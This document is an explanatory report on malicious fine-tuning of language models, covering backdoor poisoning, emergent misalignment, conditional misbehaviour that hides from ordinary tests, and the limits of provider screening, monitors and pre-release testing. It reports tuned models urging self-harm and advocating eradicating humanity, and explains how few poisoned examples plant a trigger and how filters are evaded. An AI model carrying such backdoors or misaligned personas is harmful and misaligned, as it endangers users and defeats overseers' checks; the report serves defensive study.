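In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. One of the resulting models complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. It refused 93% of harmful requests that contained something similar to the trigger.

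The same model's score on an easy science exam fell from 95% to 75%, but a provider could not have used this drop to spot the backdoor, because a copy that the researchers fine-tuned without poisoned examples fell further, to 50%. Both scores fell partly because the training had taught the models to write free-form answers, while the exam required a letter.

### Bad code and its side effects

The best-known experiment on harmful side effects, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), needed no trigger. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code contained an unrequested security flaw. The answers didn't mention the flaws.

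The tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity. This differs from a model losing its refusals, because these users had not asked for anything harmful.

How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it misbehaved about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The 6% figure is the better guide to general use, but even some of those questions invited bad behaviour, such as one that asked what the model would do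 as ruler of the world. An insurer's policyholders would probably see less misbehaviour, because typical customers' questions invite it less.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control groups that helped identify the cause. One group of models trained on secure code written for the same requests. The other trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither group became broadly misaligned, and the second group's result showed that flawed code alone couldn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the models were affected by what the answers implied about the assistant, since slipping a flaw into someone's program implies bad intentions and supplying one for a class doesn't.

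### OpenAI's explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took this idea further in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect wasn't limited to code. They built sets of 6,000 questions on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. All the incorrect sets made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct ones did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and it is harder for people to spot when they screen data by eye.

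Mild misalignment appeared even when only a quarter of the health-advice answers in the training data were incorrect, though with code it took three quarters.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This tool breaks a model's internal calculations down into many features, each of which tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. The researchers compared the features' activity before and after tuning, then tested the features whose activity had increased the most. One of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

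Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker when it is first trained to predict text from the web, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, because this makes them more probable. That character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model picks up its other behaviour along with the bad code or bad advice.

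In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They raised the misalignment rate of well-behaved models to as much as 62% by strengthening single features. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and mostly found stories about villains and domination.

These interventions are good evidence that the features help cause the misbehaviour. It is less clear why training would favour a broad character over a narrow habit. Domingues and colleagues describe competing explanations, some of which put more weight on the intent implied by the data or on the training process itself.

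Reinforcement learning can produce the effect too. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that gave high scores to incorrect answers. The training included no examples of bad answers to imitate, yet the model became misaligned in many of the subjects tested. A customer who writes the grader for a reinforcement job could reward incorrect answers in the same way. Wang and colleagues say an attacker could use either supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning services, because a filter may not flag data that is merely incorrect as malicious.

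The effect was easy to reverse. When the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code was then fine-tuned on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. A similar number of correct health answers, which had nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%.

### Replications on other models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result on GPT-4o in 2026, then tried it on 12 open-weight models. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. Only two of the 12 models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in both insecure-code runs. Three others became misaligned in one.

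Larger models were more susceptible overall, but most of that correlation comes from the few models above 200 billion weights. If the correlation holds, customers can most easily cause this damage in the models that companies most want to sell.

Training on bad medical advice had a stronger effect than training on bad code. It made all 12 models score significantly worse on the same test of alignment. Some of that decline is unsurprising, since the test's questions about harm and safety overlap with reckless medical advice. Seven of the 12 also got worse on a separate test of truthfulness. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data also had a large effect, raising the misalignment rate of Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%.

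Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment is mostly an artefact of training for too long or too aggressively. When they retrained GPT-4o with a much lower learning rate, about three quarters of it disappeared and the model still learned nearly all of the coding task. This is reassuring for honest customers, but an attacker can choose a higher learning rate.

These results are hard to rank by severity. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, using more than 3,000 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could show very different mixtures of it. The rates in earlier studies also depend on which questions the researchers asked, which model judged the answers, and how bad an answer had to be to count.

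Much of the evidence on closed models comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in 2025, but in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning rather than a customer's fine-tuning job. These results don't show whether a customer's data would affect GPT-5, Gemini or Amazon's Nova models in the same way.

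### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Betley and colleagues also trained models with a backdoor, so that they wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present. Those models became broadly misaligned only when the trigger appeared. *Conditional misalignment*, by some of the same researchers, used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's fine-tuning service to test whether several proposed remedies for emergent misalignment really removed it.

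One remedy is to mix the bad data with harmless conversations. Dubiński and colleagues did this with the insecure code, then asked the tuned models the eight standard questions, both plainly and with a cue that made the request resemble the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | No cue, up to 90% insecure code | Cue, 20% insecure code | Cue, 90% insecure code |
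|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The harmless data had confined most of the misbehaviour to requests that resembled the bad examples, so it seemed to have worked on the ordinary test.

A second dataset contained harmful answers on one topic and good answers on everything else. GPT-4o trained on a version in which 20% of the answers were harmful gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers reworded three of the questions to bring in the topic, the model gave misaligned answers between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time. Its score on a general truthfulness test was the same as before tuning.

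Dubiński and colleagues also further trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations. This worked better, reducing the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% without the cue and 0.41% with it. A test without the cue would still have missed most of the remaining misalignment.

One of the original control groups also proved to be misaligned under some conditions. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate reasons behaved well on ordinary questions, as Betley and colleagues had reported for that dataset. But when the question had a similar educational framing, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The legitimate reason had prevented broad misbehaviour in general, but it had also become a cue for it in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

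These cues resembled the training data. Because the provider has the training file, it can in principle write test questions that resemble the file and are more likely to bring out the behaviour. This is harder when an attacker has chosen a trigger that looks like a meaningless detail in a large dataset.

### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that the success of a backdoor attack depends far more on the absolute number of poisoned examples than on their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a percentage, which implied that larger datasets were safer. The amount matters to attackers because they want to use as few poisoned examples as possible when hiding a backdoor among harmless ones.

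Their largest experiments concerned pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to make them produce gibberish when a trigger appeared. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

A fine-tuning customer doesn't control pretraining, so the study's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant. When the researchers increased the clean data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed.

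They then used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. In one set of jobs, they trained it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the model switched more than 80% of the time once somewhere between 50 and 90 of them were poisoned. The number needed depended on the learning rate, and ranged from 20 to 90 in the smallest dataset.

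Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the German results. If *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples, the success rate is roughly

(2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

As *b* grows, the exponent 0.9^*b* shrinks quickly towards zero, and any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1. Dataset size has much less influence. According to the formula, a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The formula is better for showing this trend than for making exact predictions, because its constants are rounded and, as Souly and colleagues warn, other formulas could fit the same data.

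They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. Again the amount of clean data made little difference, but GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training procedure. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) also found that a small, fixed number of examples could plant a backdoor, although GPT-3.5 mostly withheld the harmful content that open-weight models went on to produce.

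Suppose an attacker plants a fixed 90 poisoned examples, the upper end of the range for the German backdoor. Suppose also that a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen examples and recognises any that are poisoned.

| Examples in the dataset | Share poisoned | Chance that the reviewer sees at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | About 60% |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | About 9% |

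An automated filter can read the whole file, but dilution makes its results harder to use too. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples, it will flag about 1,000 harmless examples in the largest dataset and at most 90 harmful ones, and somebody will have to tell them apart.

A customer who writes the whole file can add as many poisoned examples as they like, so the low number mainly makes the attack easier to conceal. The low number matters more to an outsider who can only contribute to somebody else's data. If an insurer trains its model on 100,000 real conversations, an outsider might manage to plant 90 poisoned ones among them, but probably not 5,000.

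Further fine-tuning could weaken these backdoors. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5 models with the German backdoor and trained them on examples that taught the opposite behaviour. About 100 examples were enough to bring the backdoor's success rate below 30%. But the researchers knew which behaviour they were trying to remove, and a provider looking at a suspicious model usually wouldn't know that.

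### What Sleeper Agents adds

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the usual reference for backdoors that survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code under one condition and exploitable code under another, the trigger. When the trigger was present, the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Without the trigger, the models behaved much like models without a backdoor.

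Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. None worked reliably. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the backdoor.

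This finding may not fully carry over to fine-tuning customers. Hubinger and colleagues worked at the company that developed the model, so they could decide how to train it, including on hidden reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. The backdoors persisted best in larger models and in those with hidden reasoning. A customer of a supervised fine-tuning service supplies only examples and a few settings. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service changes only a relatively small number of weights, which might explain why their backdoor in GPT-3.5 was easier to remove.

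The customer also has less need for a backdoor that survives safety training, because OpenAI describes no further round of it between a customer's job and deployment. A malicious customer therefore has to get past the data screening and the test, neither of which Sleeper Agents studied. The paper's main lesson for a provider is that a round of general safety training is not a dependable way to make a suspicious model safe.

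The behaviour in Sleeper Agents is still closer to real sabotage than switching languages is. Customers can reproduce that behaviour, since Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only in response to a trigger. This does not show whether a customer's backdoor would survive safety training as well as the laboratory's did.

### What an attacker could use

Emergent misalignment is of little use to an attacker. The attacker can't choose what the model will say or, without a trigger, to whom, and the answers are often so extreme that users would complain. If the insurer's assistant told even a few policyholders to electrocute themselves, the insurer would soon hear about it. An attacker who wants help with a crime has a far more direct method, since fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples removed GPT-3.5's refusals.

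The spread of harmful behaviour beyond the training topic can even work against the attacker. If a customer trains a model to give subtly bad financial advice, the model may also start talking about violence or world domination, which a tester could easily notice. The results from Dubiński and colleagues weaken this protection, because they show that the more obvious behaviour can stay hidden on ordinary questions. Even then, the attacker has little control over what the model says when the cue appears. In their experiments, most answers were still harmless, and the rest varied from question to question.

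A backdoor whose trigger and behaviour the attacker chooses is more useful, especially if the attacker will be the one typing the trigger. Such a trigger can be so rare that no tester will ever find it by chance, but the harmful requests still pass through the provider's computers.

An attacker who wants to harm other people has a harder choice of trigger, because one that appears in more victims' conversations is also more likely to appear in tests. Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every thousand conversations. An application with 50,000 conversations a month would then activate the backdoor about 50 times a month, while a tester who sampled 100 typical conversations would have roughly a 10% chance of encountering the trigger. These odds favour the attacker, even more so if the provider tests only openly harmful questions, in which such a trigger may never appear.

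The attacker is also limited to behaviour that a model can learn from examples and perform without supervision. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to put malicious links into code, which shows that a customer could teach a closed model a specific harmful habit in 2023. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as taking harmful actions on its own in particular situations, needs more data. The range of 50 to 90 examples comes from teaching an older model to answer in German, so the same number may not be enough for sabotage.

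## Checking the training data and limiting what the model learns

To counter a malicious fine-tuning job, a provider can check the customer's file and refuse to train on it, or alter the training so that the model learns less of the file's harmful content. Providers already screen files. Screening stops much openly harmful data, but it can miss flawed code and bad advice, and it apparently turns away some honest customers. In experiments, altered training has worked well against emergent misalignment, but several of the methods still let the model learn the behaviour in the training examples, which may be all a deliberate attacker needs.

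### What the screening looks for

Microsoft has published the most detail. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft checks the training data before training starts for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and "hate and fairness". If the check finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails this way.

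Microsoft also doesn't disclose the severity level that its training-data check uses. Its filters for models in use have a default threshold of "medium", which customers can change, but the training-data check may work differently. Microsoft says that customers cannot change the thresholds for its later test of the tuned model, even if they have customised their other filters.

The data check seems equally rigid. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a question on Microsoft's forum, describes an organisation that had approval to modify its content filters. Its training job still failed because some examples were violent, and the organisation needed those examples to build a classifier.

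OpenAI discloses less about how it screens uploaded files. The 13 harm categories in its guide to supervised tuning apply to the tuned model's answers, after training. Much of what outsiders know about the screening comes from an error message, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. The message gives two possible reasons for blocking a file: it contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or it attempts to create outputs that violate them. The first reason suggests that OpenAI tolerates some bad examples, up to an unstated limit. The second could mean that OpenAI also judges what a model would learn from the file as a whole.

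There is little information about whether Google runs safety checks on fine-tuning. In the final steps of Google Cloud's instructions for its web console, the customer selects a dataset and starts the job, and the finished model appears with the status "Succeeded". None of these steps is a safety check, although Google could run one without showing it to customers.

Microsoft's four categories cover content that is offensive or dangerous to read, so they don't cover insecure code or confident but wrong answers about car maintenance. OpenAI's usage policies are broader, yet Dubiński and colleagues used its service to tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on this kind of data: insecure code, and files in which up to 30% of the answers were dangerous. They could then use the resulting models, so neither the screening nor the later test stopped them, unless OpenAI had exempted their account from these checks.

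Adding categories would help with some of this. A provider could run a security scanner over any code in the file and catch the better-known kinds of flaw. Bad advice is much harder to catch, because the provider would need to know the right answer. Suppose a dishonest employee of an insurer trains the company's assistant to tell policyholders that they aren't covered for flood damage when they are. The examples are polite and contain nothing dangerous, and the provider has never seen the policy.

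Screening for harmful content can also miss data that weakens refusals. Stanford HAI (2024) noted that in experiments by Qi and colleagues, content moderation tools did not flag the examples that trained a model to put obedience first.

### Why checking one example at a time has a limit

A better filter would close some of these gaps, but *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that one would remain however good the filter became. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studies "pointwise" detection, in which a checker judges each example separately.

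A pointwise checker, which judges each training example separately, can miss an attack that is spread across a file. Training responds to patterns across the whole file, so a collection of examples can teach a model something that no single example contains. Each example might be one an honest customer might have submitted, with an answer that the base model might well have written itself. The checker then has no grounds for rejecting any of them, and if it rejects them anyway, it will also reject the same examples when they come from honest customers.

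If an attacker can build such a file, improving the filter doesn't help. Davies and colleagues apply the same reasoning to monitors that read one conversation at a time once the model is in use.

They tested the argument by tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service to answer multiple-choice questions on two prohibited subjects, explosives and copyright violation. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop either version of the attack. In both versions, the tuned GPT-4o correctly answered 60 of 61 new explosives questions and all 39 new copyright questions.

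The researchers then built two monitors, which used OpenAI's o1-mini to read each exchange. One looked for policy violations and the other for anything suspicious. With both running, GPT-4o still gave correct, unblocked answers to between 82% and 100% of the questions, depending on the subject and the version of the attack. The researchers expected similar results if the monitors read the training data, because the training examples resembled the exchanges the monitors had read.

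The same monitors did much better against covert malicious fine-tuning, the 2024 attack by Halawi and colleagues, cutting its success rates to between 16% and 34%. When Davies and colleagues used a stronger model as the monitor, it could often identify the harmful content that the attack was meant to hide. Carefully checking training examples one at a time is therefore worthwhile, because it stops some attacks that were covert when published, even if it can't stop every possible one.

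A provider could respond by restricting harmless tasks that involve harmful text. This would hurt customers who build moderation tools, and it would only partly solve the problem, because the attack also worked when the training file contained no harmful text. In that case, though, GPT-4o's accuracy on the copyright questions dropped to between 69% and 80%.

The experiments are weaker evidence of how much an attacker would gain. The attacker has to write the multiple-choice options first, which already takes some knowledge of the subject. The answer key also came from existing AI models, including GPT-4o, so the test measured whether the model would reveal information, not whether that information was accurate or rare. Davies and colleagues outlined a way to extend the attack to longer answers but left it for future work. They don't think the attack is the most practical one available or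 that it raises the risk in the short term.

Davies and colleagues also limit their claim to pointwise checks. A provider might still catch the attack by examining many examples together, testing the tuned model, monitoring its internal activity or changing the training. They tried a version with a more diffuse pattern, and GPT-4o mini still learned it with little loss of accuracy. That pattern should be harder to find, but they did not test this by running a detector on the whole file.

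A detector that checks the whole file and reports every pattern will raise many false alarms, because honest files are full of patterns too. Davies and colleagues also expect this kind of detection to be expensive. One way to attempt it is to give an auditing agent the whole file, along with copies of the model from before and after training.

The theoretical limit may hardly matter to an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor. If the hidden behaviour is a flaw in code or a wrong answer about insurance, the training examples that teach it can pass simply because the filter doesn't check for them.

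### Harmless files that providers rejected

A stricter filter rejects more harmless files, and customers have complained about rejections on developer forums. These complaints are anecdotes and can't be used to estimate the false positive rate, because satisfied customers have little reason to post and outsiders can't inspect the rejected files. Some of those files may have broken the rules.

In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a researcher wanted to fine-tune GPT-4o mini to classify political speech, using data that included some crude language. OpenAI had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5 but rejected this file. It also rejected a public benchmark of political opinions on Twitter that the researcher tried next. Support staff advised removing problematic examples, but the researcher could not then have compared the new model with earlier ones. Another customer reported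 a rejection even though ChatGPT had written all the training data.

Several customers had first checked their files with OpenAI's public moderation tool. One removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the tool flagged, and OpenAI still refused the rest. Another was able to train on some examples that the tool had flagged. The screening evidently uses different criteria from the public tool, so customers can't reliably check a file in advance. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) reports a similar mismatch when tuning GPT-4o at Microsoft.

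OpenAI also seems to apply stricter screening to its newer models. A developer in *Fine-tuning blocked* wrote that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but blocked it for every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model. This fits the political researcher's post, and it makes sense if OpenAI considers the newer models more dangerous.

In these complaints, people who study political argument or build tools to detect abuse need examples of what they want the model to recognise, but a filter for offensive content will flag those examples. The customers then lose much of their data or give up. One developer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it.

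Much of the frustration came from not knowing which lines to fix. Microsoft's error message, as Ayala quoted it, names the category and has a place for the line numbers of sample offending examples. OpenAI's message gives neither. More detail would help honest customers repair their files, but it would also help attackers learn what the filter detects. A provider can reduce that risk by keeping a record of failed jobs and looking more closely at customers who submit many slightly different versions of a rejected file. However, this would also flag frustrated researchers, since several people in these threads were resubmitting files in the same way.

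### Screening the customer

A provider can also consider who is uploading the file. Unlike reading the data, this doesn't depend on how well an attacker has hidden something in the examples. There seem to be no published tests of how well checks on customers stop malicious fine-tuning, so the case for them is mostly theoretical.

An identity check makes a ban harder to evade. Without one, an attacker whose training file fails can open another account and try again, and Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed attempt. A person who has proved their identity also has more to lose if the provider traces harm back to their model. But the check shows only who someone is, so it won't stop a dishonest employee of a genuine company or a thief who has taken over a verified account.

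A spending requirement makes newcomers wait and pay. Removing GPT-4's refusals cost under $245 in 2023, so even a modest requirement could cost more than the attack. It would also exclude small honest customers, such as students and some of the researchers who test these services. A determined attacker could meet it by paying for ordinary use, which would also give the account a respectable history. An attacker inside an established business would probably meet it already.

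If customers need approval to fine-tune a model, the provider can ask what the model is for and compare the answer with the training data. In its May update, Microsoft (2026) listed reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 as "gated", so customers need more than an ordinary account. If an insurer describes a claims assistant, a file full of chemistry questions will look out of place. The comparison is less useful when the file does contain conversations about claims, with bad answers planted among them.

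Approval could also make strict screening less of an obstacle for legitimate customers. For example, a provider could let an organisation train on violent text after confirming that it builds violence detectors. The customers in these complaints found no way to get such an exemption. Ayala's organisation had approval for its other filters but not for this check, and the political researcher asked OpenAI for an exemption and heard nothing for almost three weeks. But an account with an exemption is more valuable to steal, and an insider could misuse it.

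### Changing the training itself

Because the provider runs the training, it can add objectives or data of its own to what the customer supplies.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) compared several ways of doing this that a fine-tuning provider could adopt. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They asked it general questions to measure emergent misalignment, and new questions on the training data's subject to see whether it had still learned the harmful answers. They also checked whether its replies were coherent and whether each defence interfered with learning harmless tasks.

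The simplest defence is to mix good examples into the customer's file. Training on harmful answers strengthens a malicious character in the model. The added examples weaken that character because it would be unlikely to write them. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% more data, taken at random from a public collection of harmless requests and good answers.

They also found a better way to choose the examples. They took several models that they had misaligned on purpose, plus the original, well-behaved one, and measured how improbable each model found a candidate answer. If *m* is the average value for the misaligned models and *a* is the value for the original, the answer's score is

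(*m* − *a*) / (*a* + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops answers with an unusually low *a* from dominating the ranking. A high score means that the answer comes naturally to the well-behaved model but not to the misaligned ones. The researchers used the highest-scoring examples, after removing refusals, which had made the tuned model's replies less coherent. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test, since a provider wouldn't know a customer's data in advance.

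Another defence penalises drift from the base model. The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, becomes

loss = *L* + λ*D*

*L* is the usual loss, which falls as the example answers become more probable. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the base model's on the same text. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.1 in the main tests. Training favors a change that increases *D* only if it lowers *L* by more than it raises λ*D*.

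The third approach works on the model's internal activity, represented as long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers, called a persona vector, that corresponds to a trait. To find the vector for "evil", they ask the model the same questions under an instruction to be evil and under an instruction to be helpful, average its internal activity in each case, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one. They add this vector to the model's activity during training. Because the vector already supplies the malicious character, training shifts the weights less toward that character. The provider stops adding the vector when training ends, and the model goes back to behaving well.

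The first three columns of figures in the table are averages over the four harmful datasets, calculated from the results Kaczér and colleagues report for each. The last two show accuracy on harmless tasks: algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, and school mathematics that a smaller model learned through reinforcement learning. Except for the school mathematics, each underlying result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

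| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers on the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions | Altered algebra | Mathematics by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| Random safety examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 33.9% | 91.3% |
| Selected safety examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 35.7% | Not reported |
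| Drift penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 35.3% | 38.3% |

All four defences removed most of the emergent misalignment and took little extra computing. Finding the persona vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and adding 5% more data makes training about 5% longer.

How much the drift penalty affects honest customers depends on their task. With the penalty, the model could not learn the altered algebra at all, because the task required it to give familiar symbols a new meaning. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% with ordinary tuning. It is hard to say how many real customers have tasks that resemble the algebra, but an insurer that uses common words in an unusual technical sense might be one.

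The persona vector caused no such problem in supervised tuning, but in reinforcement tuning it made the model's mathematics score fall from 66.3% before training to 38.3% afterwards. The vector probably made the attempts the model was supposed to learn from worse. A provider would need a different defence for reinforcement tuning.

Kaczér and colleagues recommend selected safety examples, partly because the model still learned the harmful answers in the customer's data. They counted this as a success because they reasoned that a provider wants to prevent broad misbehaviour while still letting customers teach a model relatively harmless narrow habits. But when the customer is an attacker, the narrow habit may be the attack. Their preferred method did not prevent this, since the model gave harmful answers on the trained subject as often as it did with no defence.

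On average, the drift penalty reduced those answers by nearly half and the persona vector by about a third, so both would hinder a deliberate attacker somewhat. But with the persona vector, the model trained on insecure code still answered coding questions harmfully 51.3% of the time, almost the same rate as without it. The datasets also had no triggers, so these results don't show how well the defences would work against a backdoor.

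Mixing in good examples can also confine misbehaviour to requests that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues found this with GPT-4o even when only 10% of the mix was harmless. Kaczér and colleagues added even less harmless data and did not design their general questions to resemble the legal, medical or security examples, so some of the improvement they measured could reflect misbehaviour that those questions no longer triggered. A mostly harmless mix isn't safe either, because Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers when insecure code made up just 5% of the data.

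Inoculation prompting uses an instruction instead of a vector. During training, the provider adds a standing instruction to misbehave, so the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction, which is then removed. In tests by Kaczér and colleagues, this reduced misaligned answers from 18.8% to 11.5% on average, a much smaller reduction than the other methods achieved, though it worked better on a larger model. It also has a similar flaw. Dubiński and colleagues report that using the instruction after training brings the misbehaviour back, and that innocent instructions with similar wording can do the same. Customers of a fine-tuning service write the standing instructions for their tuned models, so they could trigger the misbehaviour.

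A provider can also block an unwanted direction during training instead of adding it. In CAFT, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, people examine directions inside the model and pick out the unwanted ones, and the provider suppresses those directions during training. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two open-weight models, with 24 billion and 32 billion weights, and gave a better balance between safety and task performance than stopping training early. The provider has to build an interpretation tool for every model it offers and have people study the output. It also has to know which directions to suppress. Researchers have learned to recognise the signs of a general tendency to be malicious, but a habit of giving wrong answers about flood cover may not leave signs they would recognise.

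A provider could also limit how long a customer trains or cap the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their open-weight models during training on insecure code. For each of the seven runs that had produced emergent misalignment, they looked for the last copy that was no more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the task, and the lowest figure was 75%, in one run of Qwen3-235B. They couldn't save such copies of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the earlier value instead.

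The task in these experiments was writing insecure code, though, so a model that kept 93% of its task performance was nearly as good at sabotage as the fully trained one. A cap on training would leave most of this attack in place.

Early stopping would also be harder to apply in a real service. Schreiber and Goldstein could find the safe copy because they had trained a second model on secure answers to the same kind of request. A provider has only the customer's file and no clean version of it, so it would have to use the base model as its standard. But even harmless fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned than its base.

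## Testing and auditing the tuned model before release

OpenAI and Microsoft both test a tuned model before the customer may use it. These tests can catch a model that has openly stopped refusing harmful requests, but they will almost always miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. An AI agent that reads the training file before questioning the model does better. In one study, such an agent caught 56.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. But if one fine-tuning job in a thousand is malicious, about 95% of the agent's alarms would be false.

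### The providers' own tests

OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, which cover hate, threats, violence, sexual content, self-harm, illegal acts, propaganda, sensitive data and advice that breaks its policies. Each category has its own pass threshold, so a model can fail on one category alone. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test questions. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations, which helps honest customers but doesn't hinder an attacker.

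Microsoft tests the tuned model with simulated conversations, as it does with base models. It checks the responses for the same four kinds of harmful content that it screens for in the training data. If the model produces too much, Microsoft blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories the model failed. Microsoft doesn't state what rate it considers acceptable. In late 2025 it kept only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", so an investigator who became suspicious of a model months later would have to repeat the test.

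Like data screening, both tests would probably miss a polite but false answer about an insurer's flood cover.

### Why a fixed set of questions misses a backdoor

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share *p* of the prompts that a tester might use. If the tester tries *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to a test of 330 prompts, the size of the set that Qi and colleagues used in 2023.

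| Prompts that set off the behaviour | Chance of at least one bad answer in 330 | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | About 3 million |

A tester will probably notice a model that misbehaves on 1% of ordinary prompts, but has almost no chance of noticing one that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger.

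One bad answer also isn't enough to fail a model. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time gives about three bad answers in 330, and even untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave more. A provider that blocked every model with three bad answers could block models nobody had tampered with.

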